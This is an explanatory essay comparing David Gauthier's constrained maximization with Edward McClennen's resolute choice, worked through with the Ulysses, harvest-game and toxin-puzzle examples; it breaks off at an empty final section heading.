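# David Gauthier and Edward McClennen on resolute choice and dynamic consistency

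## How do myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers differ?

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen both rejected a standard assumption of decision theory, that a rational agent always takes whichever available action promises the best results at the moment of choice. Gauthier, best known for *Morals by Agreement* (1986), argued that a rational agent may keep a cooperative agreement with other people even when breaking it would then bring a better result. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), McClennen argued that a rational agent may carry out an earlier plan even when a later preference, taken alone, favours dropping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes their shared view that being rational means following the method of deliberation that best serves one's concerns, even if that method doesn't always pick the best single action. McClennen's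 problem is the simpler place to begin because it can arise for one person alone, while Gauthier's involves at least two.

### Planning under a foreseen change of preference

The modern discussion of the one-person problem goes back to an article about saving by the economist Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. Strotz imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to spend over some period and chooses the spending plan that looks best today. Strotz asked whether the consumer would follow this plan if he could reconsider it later, supposing that all his expectations about his desires and means came true. In general the consumer would not, because of the way he discounts the future.

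Suppose a pleasure has a weight of 1 today, 0.5 if it is a year away and 0.4 if it is two years away. In 1956, the consumer gives pleasures in 1957 and 1958 weights of 0.5 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.25, and divides his money between the two years accordingly. When 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.5, a ratio of 2, so he wants to spend more that year than he had planned. Strotz proved that the consumer will still prefer his original plan at every later date only if the weight of a pleasure *t* years away is *k*<sup>*t*</sup>, with *k* constant, so that each further year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

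Strotz called a consumer who overlooks the conflict between his plan and his later preferences a spendthrift. A consumer who foresees the conflict can precommit, which means paying or arranging in advance to remove or penalise a later option. Strotz took his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing interest. If the consumer cannot precommit, he can pass over the plan that looks best and choose the best plan he will actually follow.

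Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses orders his crew to bind him while the ship passes the Sirens and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, used the same story and distinguished two readings of it. On one reading, the song overwhelms Ulysses's will, as a physically addictive drug might. On the other, he reassesses his options at each step in light of the interests he has then, so he expects to abandon his plan even though he will have learned nothing new. McClennen's theory concerns only agents of this second kind.

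Lotito's literature survey, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates resolute choice with a stock example from the economist Peter Hammond, in which a person would like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. If addiction destroys the ability to stop, resolving beforehand to do so doesn't help, and the person should refuse the drug at the outset, which is consistent with McClennen's theory.

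### Three ways through one decision tree

Ulysses's problem has two steps. Before he reaches the island, he either pays the crew to tie him to the mast or sails on unbound. If he sails on unbound, he chooses again once he can hear the song, between sailing home and staying with the Sirens. The earlier self is Ulysses before he reaches the island, and the later self is Ulysses once he can hear the song. The utilities are invented.

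| Outcome | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self |
|---|---|---|
| Sails home freely | 10 | 10 |
| Stays with the Sirens | 0 | 12 |
| Pays the crew to tie him to the mast | 8 | 8 |

Each column gives one self's ranking of the outcomes, and the argument involves no comparison of numbers across the two columns. The utilities also exclude any taste for keeping resolutions for their own sake. McClennen accepted that some people have this taste, but he wanted a defence of resolve that did not depend on it.

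A plan specifies what to choose at every point the chooser can reach by following it. A myopic chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether he will later abandon it. Before reaching the island, Ulysses values sailing home unbound at 10, sailing home bound at 8 and staying on the island at 0, so he plans to sail home unbound. Once he is within earshot, sailing home is still worth 10 but staying is now worth 12, so he stays. By his earlier ranking, this is the worst of the three outcomes, and he could have had 8. A myopic chooser may still plan far ahead. McClennen's example is a woman who saves for Christmas presents but doesn't anticipate that she will want to spend the money before December.

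A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and adopts only a plan that he will then want to carry out. Ulysses reasons backward from the end of the decision tree. Within earshot of the Sirens, he would value staying at 12 and sailing home at 10, so he would stay, an outcome his earlier self values at 0. He therefore rejects the plan of sailing home unbound, because he would not follow it. His remaining options are worth 0 and 8, so he has himself tied to the mast, which gives both selves 8.

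A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and follows it, even when he would choose differently if he considered the later choice alone. Ulysses sets off unbound, hears the song and sails home, and both selves get 10. A sophisticated chooser instead fits his plan to the later choice he predicts he will make. McClennen held that a resolute chooser should keep to his plan only while events unfold as he expected, so news of a storm on the route home would free Ulysses to reconsider.

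### What each chooser gives up

McClennen described the three choosers by which conditions on rational planning they meet. *Justifying Rational Choice* (Verbeek 2007) gives plain versions of the three relevant conditions.

Under dynamic consistency, a plan acceptable at the start stays acceptable at each later step, provided that the agent has learned nothing unforeseen. Under separability, the agent chooses at each point as he would if he faced the remaining options with no past plan. Under the remaining condition, which McClennen called normal-form and extensive-form coincidence, an agent plans for the same outcome whether he can settle everything with one choice or has to make several. In the one-choice version of the Ulysses story, he sets any of the three courses in harbour, and the ship then follows it by itself, without charge.

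With the preferences in the table, Ulysses cannot meet all three conditions. If he could fix the ship's whole course in harbour, he would set it to sail home freely. The coincidence condition then requires him to adopt the same plan when he has to steer in two steps. Dynamic consistency requires that he still find the plan acceptable when he hears the song. But separability requires him to stay, because someone with his later preferences who was near the island and had no earlier plan would choose 12 over 10. Verbeek notes, citing McClennen's proof, that this conflict never arises for an agent whose preferences are stable and otherwise satisfy standard decision theory.

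| Chooser | Earlier self gets | Later self gets | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Same plan in one step or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0 | 12 | Breaks | Meets | Meets |
| Sophisticated | 8 | 8 | Meets | Meets | Breaks |
| Resolute | 10 | 10 | Meets | Breaks | Meets |

The myopic Ulysses satisfies coincidence only in his plans. He plans to sail home both when he can set the ship's course in harbour and when he has to steer himself, but in the second case he drops the plan. The sophisticated Ulysses never drops a plan. Once tied to the mast he has nothing left to decide, so he satisfies dynamic consistency trivially. But he violates coincidence, because in the two-step problem he accepts a loss to be tied to the mast, while he would sail home without that loss if he could set the course in harbour. The resolute Ulysses makes the same plan in both versions and carries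 it out. This violates separability, because at the second step he chooses 10 over 12, which he would not do if he came to the island afresh.

Separability expresses the basic idea that a choice should depend on what one can still bring about. McClennen thought that it ruled out something just as basic, remarking that under separability "the notion of a commitment to a plan has no meaning" (quoted by the philosopher Adrian Piper in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*). Under separability, a decision made at one time has no force at the next unless the agent would make it again, looking only at the consequences still open.

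### The argument from the cost of precommitment

McClennen's case against separability is practical. The sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast, which leaves both selves with 8 where they could have had 10. McClennen identified two further drawbacks that a single number may not capture. Precommitment takes away freedom, because other people or devices act in the agent's place. It is also inflexible, since a man tied to a mast can do little if his crew mutinies. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his book, McClennen (1990) describes an entrepreneur who charges a modest fee for a service that the sophisticated agent could have performed for himself.

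This argument uses the same standard as the critics of myopic choice, which is how well the chooser does. Those critics commonly object that an exploiter can lead a myopic chooser through a series of bets or trades to a sure loss, while a sophisticated chooser foresees the loss and refuses. McClennen argued that if this standard favors sophisticated choice over myopic choice, it also favors resolute choice over sophisticated choice. Defenders of separability therefore cannot easily appeal to results. Some, including Hammond, appeal instead to consistency. They hold that a person should choose the same way at a point inside a decision tree as they would if they faced the same options afresh. McClennen replied that after forty years of debate many people still had the opposite intuition. At best, that reply shows that intuition favors neither side, so his case has to rest on what sophisticated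 choosers lose.

He granted that the losses count against sophisticated choice only if the agent can avoid them. If Ulysses could not keep to his plan of sailing home, 8 would be the best he could get and the mast would be worth using, which is what critics of resolute choice maintain.

McClennen also limited his defense of resolute choice to plans from which both the earlier and the later self gain. This excludes plans that the earlier self imposes to serve only the preferences held at the time of planning. He took the idea from the economist Menahem Yaari, who had compared a person with shifting preferences to two players in a game who pursue separate interests and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. According to Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, the agent must be able to defend the plan both when planning and when choosing, because it saves resources that he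 values at both times.

The test compares the resolute plan with the outcome that a sophisticated chooser would reach. In the Ulysses tree, the plan passes because the earlier and later selves both get 10 instead of 8. The comparison leaves out staying with the Sirens, the later self's favorite outcome, worth 12 to it, because an earlier self who expected the later self to stay would have prevented it by choosing the mast.

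A small change makes the condition fail. Suppose the later self enjoys the mast, because he can hear the whole song from there in safety, and values it at 11 instead of 8. The sophisticated chooser still chooses the mast, since the earlier self still compares 8 with 0. But the resolute plan now gives the earlier self 10 instead of 8 and the later self 10 instead of 11, so McClennen's argument no longer gives the later self a reason to sail home. The case for resolve therefore depends on how the later self ranks sailing home against the mast, and how much he likes the Sirens doesn't affect it.

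Even with the original numbers, the later self would do best by defecting. Once he is unbound and within earshot, the mast is no longer an option, and keeping to the plan is worth 10 to him while defecting is worth 12. Piper gives a case with the same structure, in which Irene plans to diet, expects to give up, and considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. Keeping to the diet is worth 5 to her when she plans and 3 when she is hungry; the wired jaw is worth 4 and 1; abandoning the diet is worth 1 and 5. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at having escaped the wire can move the hungry Irene to keep to her diet. They may well do so in practice, but in Piper's figures the hungry Irene still ranks giving up first. If gratitude reversed that ranking, she would want to keep to the diet and would need no resolve. Both selves do better under the plan than with the mast or the wire, which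 gives the earlier self a good reason to make the plan. Whether it also gives the later self a reason to carry the plan out is the most disputed point in the theory.

McClennen wrote that an agent who doubts her own capacity for rational choice has a weaker case for resolve. In the Ulysses example, if the earlier self gives himself a probability *q* of holding to the plan, sailing unbound has an expected value to him of 10*q*, since he gets 0 if he gives way. Being tied to the mast is worth 8 for certain, so he should choose that unless *q* is above 0.8. For fully rational agents, McClennen drew a much stronger conclusion, that weakness of will is a sign of imperfect rationality and advice about precommitment is meant for people who are not fully rational. He saw a parallel in Gauthier's argument for constrained maximization, the disposition to keep fair, mutually beneficial arrangements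 with others whom one expects to do the same.

### Agents who violate the independence axiom

The 1990 book was mainly about the dynamic consistency of agents whose evaluations do not fit expected utility theory, rather than about changing tastes, as McClennen (1990) explains in *Connections*, one of its later chapters. In expected utility theory, an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability and maximizes the sum. Under the theory's independence axiom, an agent who prefers A to B also prefers any given chance of A to the same chance of B, if the rest of the gamble is identical. Lotito describes a well-known kind of violation, in which a person prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, yet prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. She might face a decision tree that ends with nothing 66 times in 100 and otherwise leads to a choice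 between the certain $2,400 and the 33/34 gamble. At the start she prefers the plan of gambling, which amounts to a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 (0.34 × 33/34 = 0.33), but if she reaches the choice, she prefers the certain money. Her preference reverses as Ulysses's does, but here because part of the risk has passed. In *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency*, McClennen (1990) accepted the general result that an agent who violates independence will break dynamic consistency in some tree, if she meets separability and coincidence and ranks the options in a one-step choice by their prospects. Hammond took the threat of inconsistency as an argument for the axiom. McClennen answered that the agent can instead drop separability and gamble as she planned. A sophisticated agent might pay someone a small fee to hold her to the gamble, while a resolute agent takes the same gamble without paying the fee,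 which leaves her better off however the draw turns out. Etchart (2002) later reached a compatible conclusion, that people who depart from expected utility theory can be dynamically consistent, because the usual arguments against this depend on unstated assumptions that one may reasonably give up.

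## How does constrained maximization relate to resolute choice?

Ulysses only has to predict his own later choice. In Gauthier's main example, the agent's neighbour also predicts what the agent will later choose, and she refuses to cooperate if she expects no help in return.

### The harvest game

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) retells David Hume's story about two farmers. The early farmer's crops will be ready next week and the late farmer's a week after that. Both do better if they harvest both crops together than if each works alone. Gauthier removed the usual reasons for returning a favour. The early farmer is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect and no future harvests to consider, and he doesn't care about his neighbour. Gauthier gave no numbers, but these payoffs fit his story.

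| What happens | Early farmer gets | Late farmer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 4 | 4 |
| Only the late farmer helps | 6 | 0 |
| Only the early farmer helps | 0 | 6 |
| Neither helps | 2 | 2 |

The late farmer decides first, reasoning backward from the early farmer's choice. If she helps him, he gets 4 by returning the help and 6 by not returning it. A straightforward maximizer, Gauthier's name for an agent who always takes the available action with the highest expected utility, will not return it, so she would get 0. If she refuses, he will not help her either, since he would get 0 by helping and 2 by working alone, and she will get 2. She therefore refuses, and both harvest alone for 2 when they could have had 4. A promise from the early farmer changes nothing, because both know that he would have no reason to keep it.

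The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* treats Hume's story as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move in turn. In the ordinary version, they choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The entry contrasts this with games in which each player likes joint cooperation best. If the early farmer got only 3 by taking help and giving none, he would return it willingly, the late farmer would know this, and they would have no difficulty cooperating. With a payoff of 6, knowing him better doesn't help her, because she correctly foresees that he will defect.

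### Choosing a disposition

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by Agreement*, approached the problem through Hobbes's Foole, who grants that it is rational to make agreements but doubts that it is rational to keep them when he would gain more by breaking them. Gauthier answered by comparing dispositions instead of single acts, and he defended the constrained maximizer's disposition to keep fair arrangements with like-minded people. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, explains that a constrained maximizer acts on a joint strategy, a combination of actions with one for each participant, and does his part if he is assured that the others will do theirs. When people can't talk beforehand, the joint strategy is the one they would have agreed on through rational bargaining.

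Suppose first that the farmers can see each other's dispositions. The late farmer refuses to help a straightforward maximizer, who gets 2, but she helps a constrained maximizer, who gets 4. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, observed that the constrained maximizer gains from the opportunities his disposition brings him, not from the choices he makes when he has them. Once the late farmer has helped him, returning the help leaves him 2 worse off.

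McClennen also distinguished this disposition from ordinary prudence. When two people will meet many times, a straightforward maximizer may return favours to keep them coming. Only a constrained maximizer returns a favour in the last round, and the harvest game has just one round. Straightforward maximizers would also cooperate if both players could keep revising their announced choices until neither wanted to change, and a referee then carried the choices out. They would do so because neither could defect while the other cooperated.

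People read one another's intentions imperfectly. Parfit (2001) remarked that it would be even better to appear trustworthy while being ready to break promises whenever doing so was to one's advantage. On Parfit's account, Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to always hide their intentions. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, puts the point in terms of probability, saying that others are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximizer if he is one.

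How much more likely this has to be depends on the payoffs and on how many constrained maximizers there are. Suppose two people from a large population play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, choosing at the same time. Dividing the harvest payoffs by 6 gives 1 to a lone defector, 2/3 each for mutual cooperation, 1/3 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers, *p* the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained maximizer when they meet. In all other cases both defect and get 1/3.

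A constrained maximizer gains 1/3 over mutual defection when he cooperates with another, which has probability *rp*. He loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer exploits him, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 when he exploits someone, which has probability *rq*. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

- Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3
- Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

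The constrained maximizer does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. This simplifies to *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than three times *q* for constrained maximization to have the higher expected utility. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained maximizer expects about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximizer expects more, 0.43 against 0.42. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed 11, and even if almost everyone is, it must exceed 2. A lone constrained maximizer can gain nothing from the disposition and may lose by it.

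Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objected that Gauthier's argument fits only a single chooser entering a population that simply follows rules. This newcomer can treat *r*, the proportion of constrained maximizers, as a fact about the population, but two rational people who are each still choosing a disposition cannot. Franssen found that both would choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

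Constrained maximization also risks circularity when two constrained maximizers meet. If each will cooperate only if the other will, neither yet has a reason to begin. The philosopher Peter Danielson dealt with this by writing computer programs to play the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of them approximates constrained maximization and cooperates with its own copies. But Danielson also wrote a program with a harsher rule, which cooperates only with players who would otherwise defect. It does as well as constrained maximization against its own copies and better against unconditional cooperators, whom it exploits. With the harvest payoffs, it gets 6 from them, while a constrained maximizer gets 4. Access to cooperation is therefore an argument against straightforward maximization, but it doesn't show that Gauthier's disposition is the best alternative.

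Gauthier's requirement that the arrangements be fair needs a separate argument. Koons explains that people who accept any bargain that beats working alone invite others to demand nearly all of the gain, so Gauthier thought it rational to refuse unfair terms. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman replied that each person does better to accept unfair terms and let others discourage greedy offers by refusing them. Koons proposes refusing to cooperate with people who accept unfair terms as well as with those who demand them. McClennen pointed out that Gauthier's case for a cooperative disposition is logically independent of his account of fairness. In the harvest game the two farmers gain equally, so the question of fair terms can be set aside.

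### Parfit's objection and Gauthier's reply

Derek Parfit objects that a disposition can be worth having even if the acts it produces are irrational. Suppose the early farmer could take a pill that made him return favours. Taking it would be rational, because the late farmer would then help him, raising his payoff from 2 to 4. But when he later returned the help, he would give up 2 and gain nothing, and his reason for taking the pill would not be a reason for that act.

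In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier attributed the objection to someone who, he noted, "might be Derek Parfit". He replied that the early farmer needs to give a sincere assurance, because he is a poor liar and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. To be sincere, the farmer must believe that he will return the help. As a rational person who knows that he is rational, he can believe this only if he expects to have sufficient reason to do it. The objector therefore cannot say that the farmer will have some reason to return the help but a better reason not to, because the farmer would know this and could not give the assurance. Nor can the objector say that the reason for helping is the stronger one now but will be the weaker one later, because the farmer would foresee the change. The objector can then only propose that the farmer make himself believe, falsely, that he will have sufficient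 reason, which would mean that it is rational for him to make himself irrational.

Gauthier thought this proposal was appealing because of a mistaken comparison between action and belief. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how someone arrived at it, so a belief may be useful to hold even though the evidence is against it. The objector judges actions by a similar outside standard, whether they bring the best results from the moment of acting. Gauthier saw no reason to accept this standard for single actions. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, and his way of deliberating affects his life through both the actions it selects and the actions it makes possible. If he deliberates in a way that will lead him to return the help, he can give a sincere assurance, and he ends up with 4 instead of 2. Gauthier concluded that this way of deliberating is rational, and that returning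 the help is rational because such deliberation selects it.

The farmer would get even more, a payoff of 6, by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. Gauthier agreed that the farmer can do each of these things, but held that he cannot choose them together, because in giving a sincere assurance he intends to keep it. The best course he can choose as a whole is worth 4. Gauthier also considered the reply that 2 is the best a rational person in this position can get, just as someone without a talent for deception must forgo its benefits. He answered that being rational does not limit what someone can do the way lacking a talent does. A rational person chooses among the actions open to him, and the farmer can return the help.

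Gauthier claimed that the objector's account makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, and that another account is better because it avoids this. He did not accuse the objector of contradicting himself. Someone who thinks that rationality, like other good qualities, can have bad effects will not find Gauthier's argument decisive.

Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had turned the objection against Gauthier's own standard, under which an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that maximizes the utility of the person who has it. Before the late farmer decides whether to help, the early farmer does best with a cooperative disposition. Once she has helped, he does best with a defector's, so by this standard he should change dispositions and then defect. If he can't change, his disposition forces him to help and he isn't choosing rationally.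 Gauthier's 1994 account avoids this result only if the effects of the whole course of action count, including the help the early farmer has already received. His critics hold that only future effects count.

Macintosh's own solution was that a rational person who expects a Prisoner's Dilemma should replace his preferences with ones that make cooperating with suitably similar people the maximizing choice. McClennen also connected cooperation with a change in what the agent prefers to do, but he attributed the change to the agent's commitment to a plan.

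### From two selves to two people

McClennen's 1985 paper *Prisoner's Dilemma and Resolute Choice* applied resolute choice to interaction before *Morals by Agreement* appeared. The collection that published it also included an essay by Gauthier on constrained maximization. In the 1988 article, McClennen addressed Gauthier's theory directly and treated keeping an agreement as carrying out a plan.

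In the harvest game, the early farmer plans to accept help next week and return it the week after. Like Ulysses, he has a plan that is better than his alternative, but he will be able to do better still by dropping it halfway. If he is resolute, he returns the help, and a neighbour who knows this will help him because she then gets 4 instead of 2. She needs no resolve of her own. In 1993 McClennen analysed a game with this structure and concluded that the player who moves last is in conflict only with her own future self, because the other player would cooperate if sure of her last move. She could pay a third party to guarantee that move, but in McClennen's figures each player then gets 3 instead of the 4 they would get by relying on her resolve. The early farmer's plan also meets McClennen's condition that both selves gain, since he prefers 4 to 2 both when he plans and when he acts.

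Ulysses's ranking of the outcomes reverses when he hears the Sirens, but the early farmer ranks 6 above 4 and 4 above 2 throughout. McClennen acknowledged that even at the outset, a person in the farmer's position would most like to have the other's trust and then defect. If the farmer did so, only his neighbour would have a complaint, whereas Ulysses's earlier self has one if Ulysses abandons his plan. The farmer cannot get this outcome because his neighbour can see what he is disposed to do. The case for resolve in the harvest game therefore depends on her ability to predict him, just as Gauthier's argument depends on recognition.

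McClennen secured this by making the idealizing assumption that the players are fully rational and all know that they are, and that they also know the structure of the game and one another's preferences. Without that knowledge, a late farmer who thinks the early farmer will return her help with probability *x* expects 4*x* from helping and 2 from refusing, so she should help only if *x* is above one half. McClennen accepted that such uncertainty often makes caution rational.

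McClennen then extended the argument to players who choose at the same time. In standard game theory, each player should form an expectation about the other's choice and respond to it as he would to an equally likely natural event, such as a change in the weather. A farmer who chooses this way gains 2 by defecting, whether the other cooperates (6 instead of 4) or defects (2 instead of 0). McClennen regarded this reasoning as another form of separability, the requirement to treat each choice as though no plan lay behind it. He rejected it on the same ground as before, because players who reason this way get 2 each while resolute players get 4. His standard was still individual rationality, since each player cooperates to advance his own interests. But this is a larger step than the one from Ulysses to the early farmer, because both players need resolve and neither can wait to see whether the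 other has it. McClennen expected only a few readers to accept his conclusions about such games.

McClennen applied the same reasoning to people who can act unseen. In Plato's story, Gyges has a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to seize a throne. McClennen imagined that everyone has such a ring and that each person loses more from the others' use of their rings than he gains from using his own. He argued that if they all know one another to be rational, it is rational for each to leave the ring unused, even though no one could trace a defection to the person responsible.

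In the 1988 article, McClennen remarked that "constrained maximizer" is perhaps a misleading name for his agent. When the early farmer returns the help, he prefers doing so to keeping his time for himself, because it is part of the plan he has adopted. He takes the available action he most prefers, so nothing constrains his maximizing. He fails to maximize only with respect to his preferences over outcomes considered apart from the plan, where he still ranks 6 above 4. McClennen suggested that in some situations it is useful, and therefore rational, to have preferences that depend on context. He knew that such preferences often look irrational. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented choices that change with the description of the options.

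### Where each theory starts

Gauthier and McClennen both judge a way of choosing by how well it serves the agent's own concerns, and neither requires anyone to cooperate with people who are likely to defect. In his 1993 article, McClennen thought that the differences between his argument and Gauthier's were unimportant for his purposes.

The theories differ in scope because Gauthier began with conflict between people and McClennen with conflict within one person. Sugden notes that in *Morals by Agreement* Gauthier accepted the standard theory for decisions that involve only one rational agent and applied constrained maximization only to cooperation. His 1986 theory therefore did not help Ulysses, who has no partner to persuade. McClennen first revised the theory of individual choice and then extended it to cooperation, so his account also covers a person saving alone or facing a gamble.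 However, resolute choice doesn't settle which of several beneficial agreements people should make. McClennen credited Gauthier with making clear that a theory of cooperation also needs a theory of bargaining.

Gauthier's later work moved towards McClennen's. In *Assure and Threaten* he called McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* groundbreaking. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) reports that Gauthier stopped defending *Morals by Agreement* in 1993 and tried again to derive cooperation from rationality alone, this time within McClennen's framework of resoluteness.

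## Where do Gauthier and McClennen disagree?

Gauthier and McClennen both think the early farmer should return the help he has received, but they disagree about whether he wants to. They also use different tests for when someone may abandon a plan.

### Preference at the moment of action

In McClennen's theory, the early farmer returns the help willingly, because he has a plan-dependent preference for doing what he planned. McClennen could therefore keep the orthodox rule that a rational agent never acts against his preferences among actions at the time of choice. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Piper explains that on this view the earlier self's deliberation produces a rule, which then shapes the later self's preferences.

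Gauthier thought McClennen had conceded too much to orthodox theory. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he objected that McClennen still expected each separate choice to maximize something when the agent makes it. Gauthier allowed counter-preferential choice, in which an agent chooses one action while preferring another. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff classes Gauthier's theory as a "commitment account". On such accounts, an intention and a belief about how to carry it out together form a complete reason for acting, without support from desires or preferences.

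Gauthier and McClennen disagree about what to tell the early farmer if he remembers his plan and still prefers to stay at home. McClennen cannot advise him to act against that preference, and can only reply that a fully rational farmer would have preferred to follow the plan. Gauthier can tell him that he has sufficient reason to help, regardless of what he now prefers.

McClennen has to explain how adopting a plan creates a new preference, and if it always does, the agent seems to need little resolve to carry the plan out. Gauthier defended acting against one's present preferences by appealing to the benefits of being able to commit oneself, so he needed a test for which commitments are worth keeping.

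### Gauthier's test for keeping an assurance

Gauthier reached his 1994 test by rejecting two simpler rules. Both use the notion of an action being "intentionally compatible" with what an agent did earlier, meaning that he could have done those earlier things while intending this action. Breaking a sincere assurance fails this condition, because nobody can sincerely give an assurance while intending to break it. The simplest rule is to choose the best action compatible with everything one has done.

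This rule is too strict. Suppose a man sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The other person would hardly mind if he didn't come. Gauthier thought it clearly rational to break the promise, but the rule forbids breaking it.

A second rule would require compatibility only with earlier actions that were rational. The man can then break his foolish promise, but a buyer who offered $100 for an object when he should have known that its owner would take $50 can also break his promise to pay. Once he has the object, he can reason that his offer was irrationally high and pay nothing, if the owner can neither make him pay nor damage his reputation. An owner who expected this would not hand over the object, so the buyer would lose a purchase he wanted.

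Gauthier's final test compares keeping the assurance with never having given it. If the object is worth $120 to the buyer, paying $100 leaves him $20 better off than making no offer. He should therefore pay, although a better offer would have left him $70 ahead. The man who promised to meet would be worse off keeping his promise than if he had made none, so he should do whatever is now best for him.

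The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder case. A wealthy scholar will pay a woman a million dollars at midnight if he then believes that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserable for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is a shrewd judge of intentions, so she is unlikely to deceive him. By eight she will either have the money or not, and drinking will not change that. Kavka concluded that drinking could not be rational, which makes it hard to see how a rational person could form the intention.

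By Gauthier's test she should drink, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. He imagined that she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a time lock set to release the toxin into her mouth at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of her intention, the million dollars would make the arrangement well worthwhile. Gauthier argued that she would do better still to decide to drink and avoid the night on the couch. McClennen had made the same argument against paying for precommitment. His condition that both selves gain would also favour drinking here, because the woman prefers the money with the illness to no money both when she forms the intention and when the time comes to drink. On McClennen's account, however, a rational woman would come to prefer drinking, while on Gauthier's she may drink although she would rather not.

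An opponent can agree about the couch and still deny that drinking is rational, since only the intention earns the money. Gauthier replied that on this view a rational person has to outwit her own rationality, and he called it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Levy argues in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* that Gauthier fails to show that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Uzan-Milofsky objects that the puzzle doesn't belong in a theory of cooperation, because the scholar pays for an intention and nothing depends on whether the woman carries it out. The late farmer, by contrast, needs actual help with her harvest. This difference doesn't affect the result of Gauthier's test, which compares only how well the agent herself does.

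### Failed threats and unlucky assurances

Gauthier changed his mind about threats because of the same test. In his example, two farmers have always maintained a shared lane together. One plans to stop, expecting his neighbour to maintain it alone. She threatens to let the lane decay if he stops, which would hurt them both.

Suppose that if she makes no threat, she will maintain the lane alone, which is worth 0 to her. If the threat works, she gets 10. If her neighbour resists and she carries it out, she gets −5. With a 10 per cent chance that he resists, the threat has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. In a 1984 article on deterrence, Gauthier had argued that if making such a threat is rational, carrying it out is rational too. On that view, she should let the lane decay if her neighbour resists.

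Under the 1994 test, however, she should not carry out the threat, because letting the lane decay is worth −5 to her and she would have had 0 if she had made no threat. Being rational, she knows this beforehand, so she cannot sincerely make the threat. If her neighbour would see through a bluff, she gets 0 instead of an expected 8.5.

Gauthier changed his view because an agent whose threat has failed knows that making it was not to her advantage. The farmer knows this once her neighbour has resisted, even if she was right to expect the threat to work. By contrast, someone who has to keep an assurance has usually already benefited from giving it. When the early farmer's turn comes to help, he has already received the help he wanted.

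Some assurances nevertheless carry the same kind of risk as threats. Gauthier gave a version of the harvest story in which mutual help is worth 8 to the early farmer with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Working alone is worth 5 to him. He would gain on average from an unconditional assurance, since 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But if he is unlucky, returning the help leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so by Gauthier's test he should not return it. He can therefore sincerely promise to help only if he is lucky. The late farmer gets 9 by working alone, 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't. His conditional promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, so she refuses. The farmers get 5 and 9 instead of the 6.4 and 10 they could have expected from mutual help.

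McClennen's requirements conflict in this case. The farmer foresaw that he might be unlucky, so he has no reason under dynamic consistency to abandon the plan. But if he is unlucky, his later self gets less than a sophisticated chooser would have, so the plan fails the condition that the earlier and later selves both gain.

Gauthier recovered some of these losses by considering policies. If the farmer makes threats as a matter of policy, she should compare carrying one out with never having had the policy. If she makes ten threats like the one about the lane and one fails, she gains 9 × 10 − 5 = 85. She is better off than with no policy, so she should carry out the failed threat. Gauthier's own example was a firm that retaliates whenever a competitor cuts prices.

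A policy of making threats cannot include what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one so harmful to carry out that a single failure would outweigh all the policy's benefits. Suppose a threat gains an agent 10 if it works and loses her 5,000 if she has to carry it out, and the chance of resistance is one in a thousand. The threat's expected value is still about 5, but she could not sincerely make it. Gauthier thus gave up his general defence of deterrence but did not rule out every threat.

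Gauthier accepted that his theory rules out some profitable commitments, because an agent who carried out an apocalyptic threat would knowingly bring disaster on herself. This weakens his complaint that orthodox theory is self-defeating, although orthodox theory rules out more such commitments. He conceded that no account of rational deliberation can make a person's life go best as judged from every point in time.

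### When preferences shift

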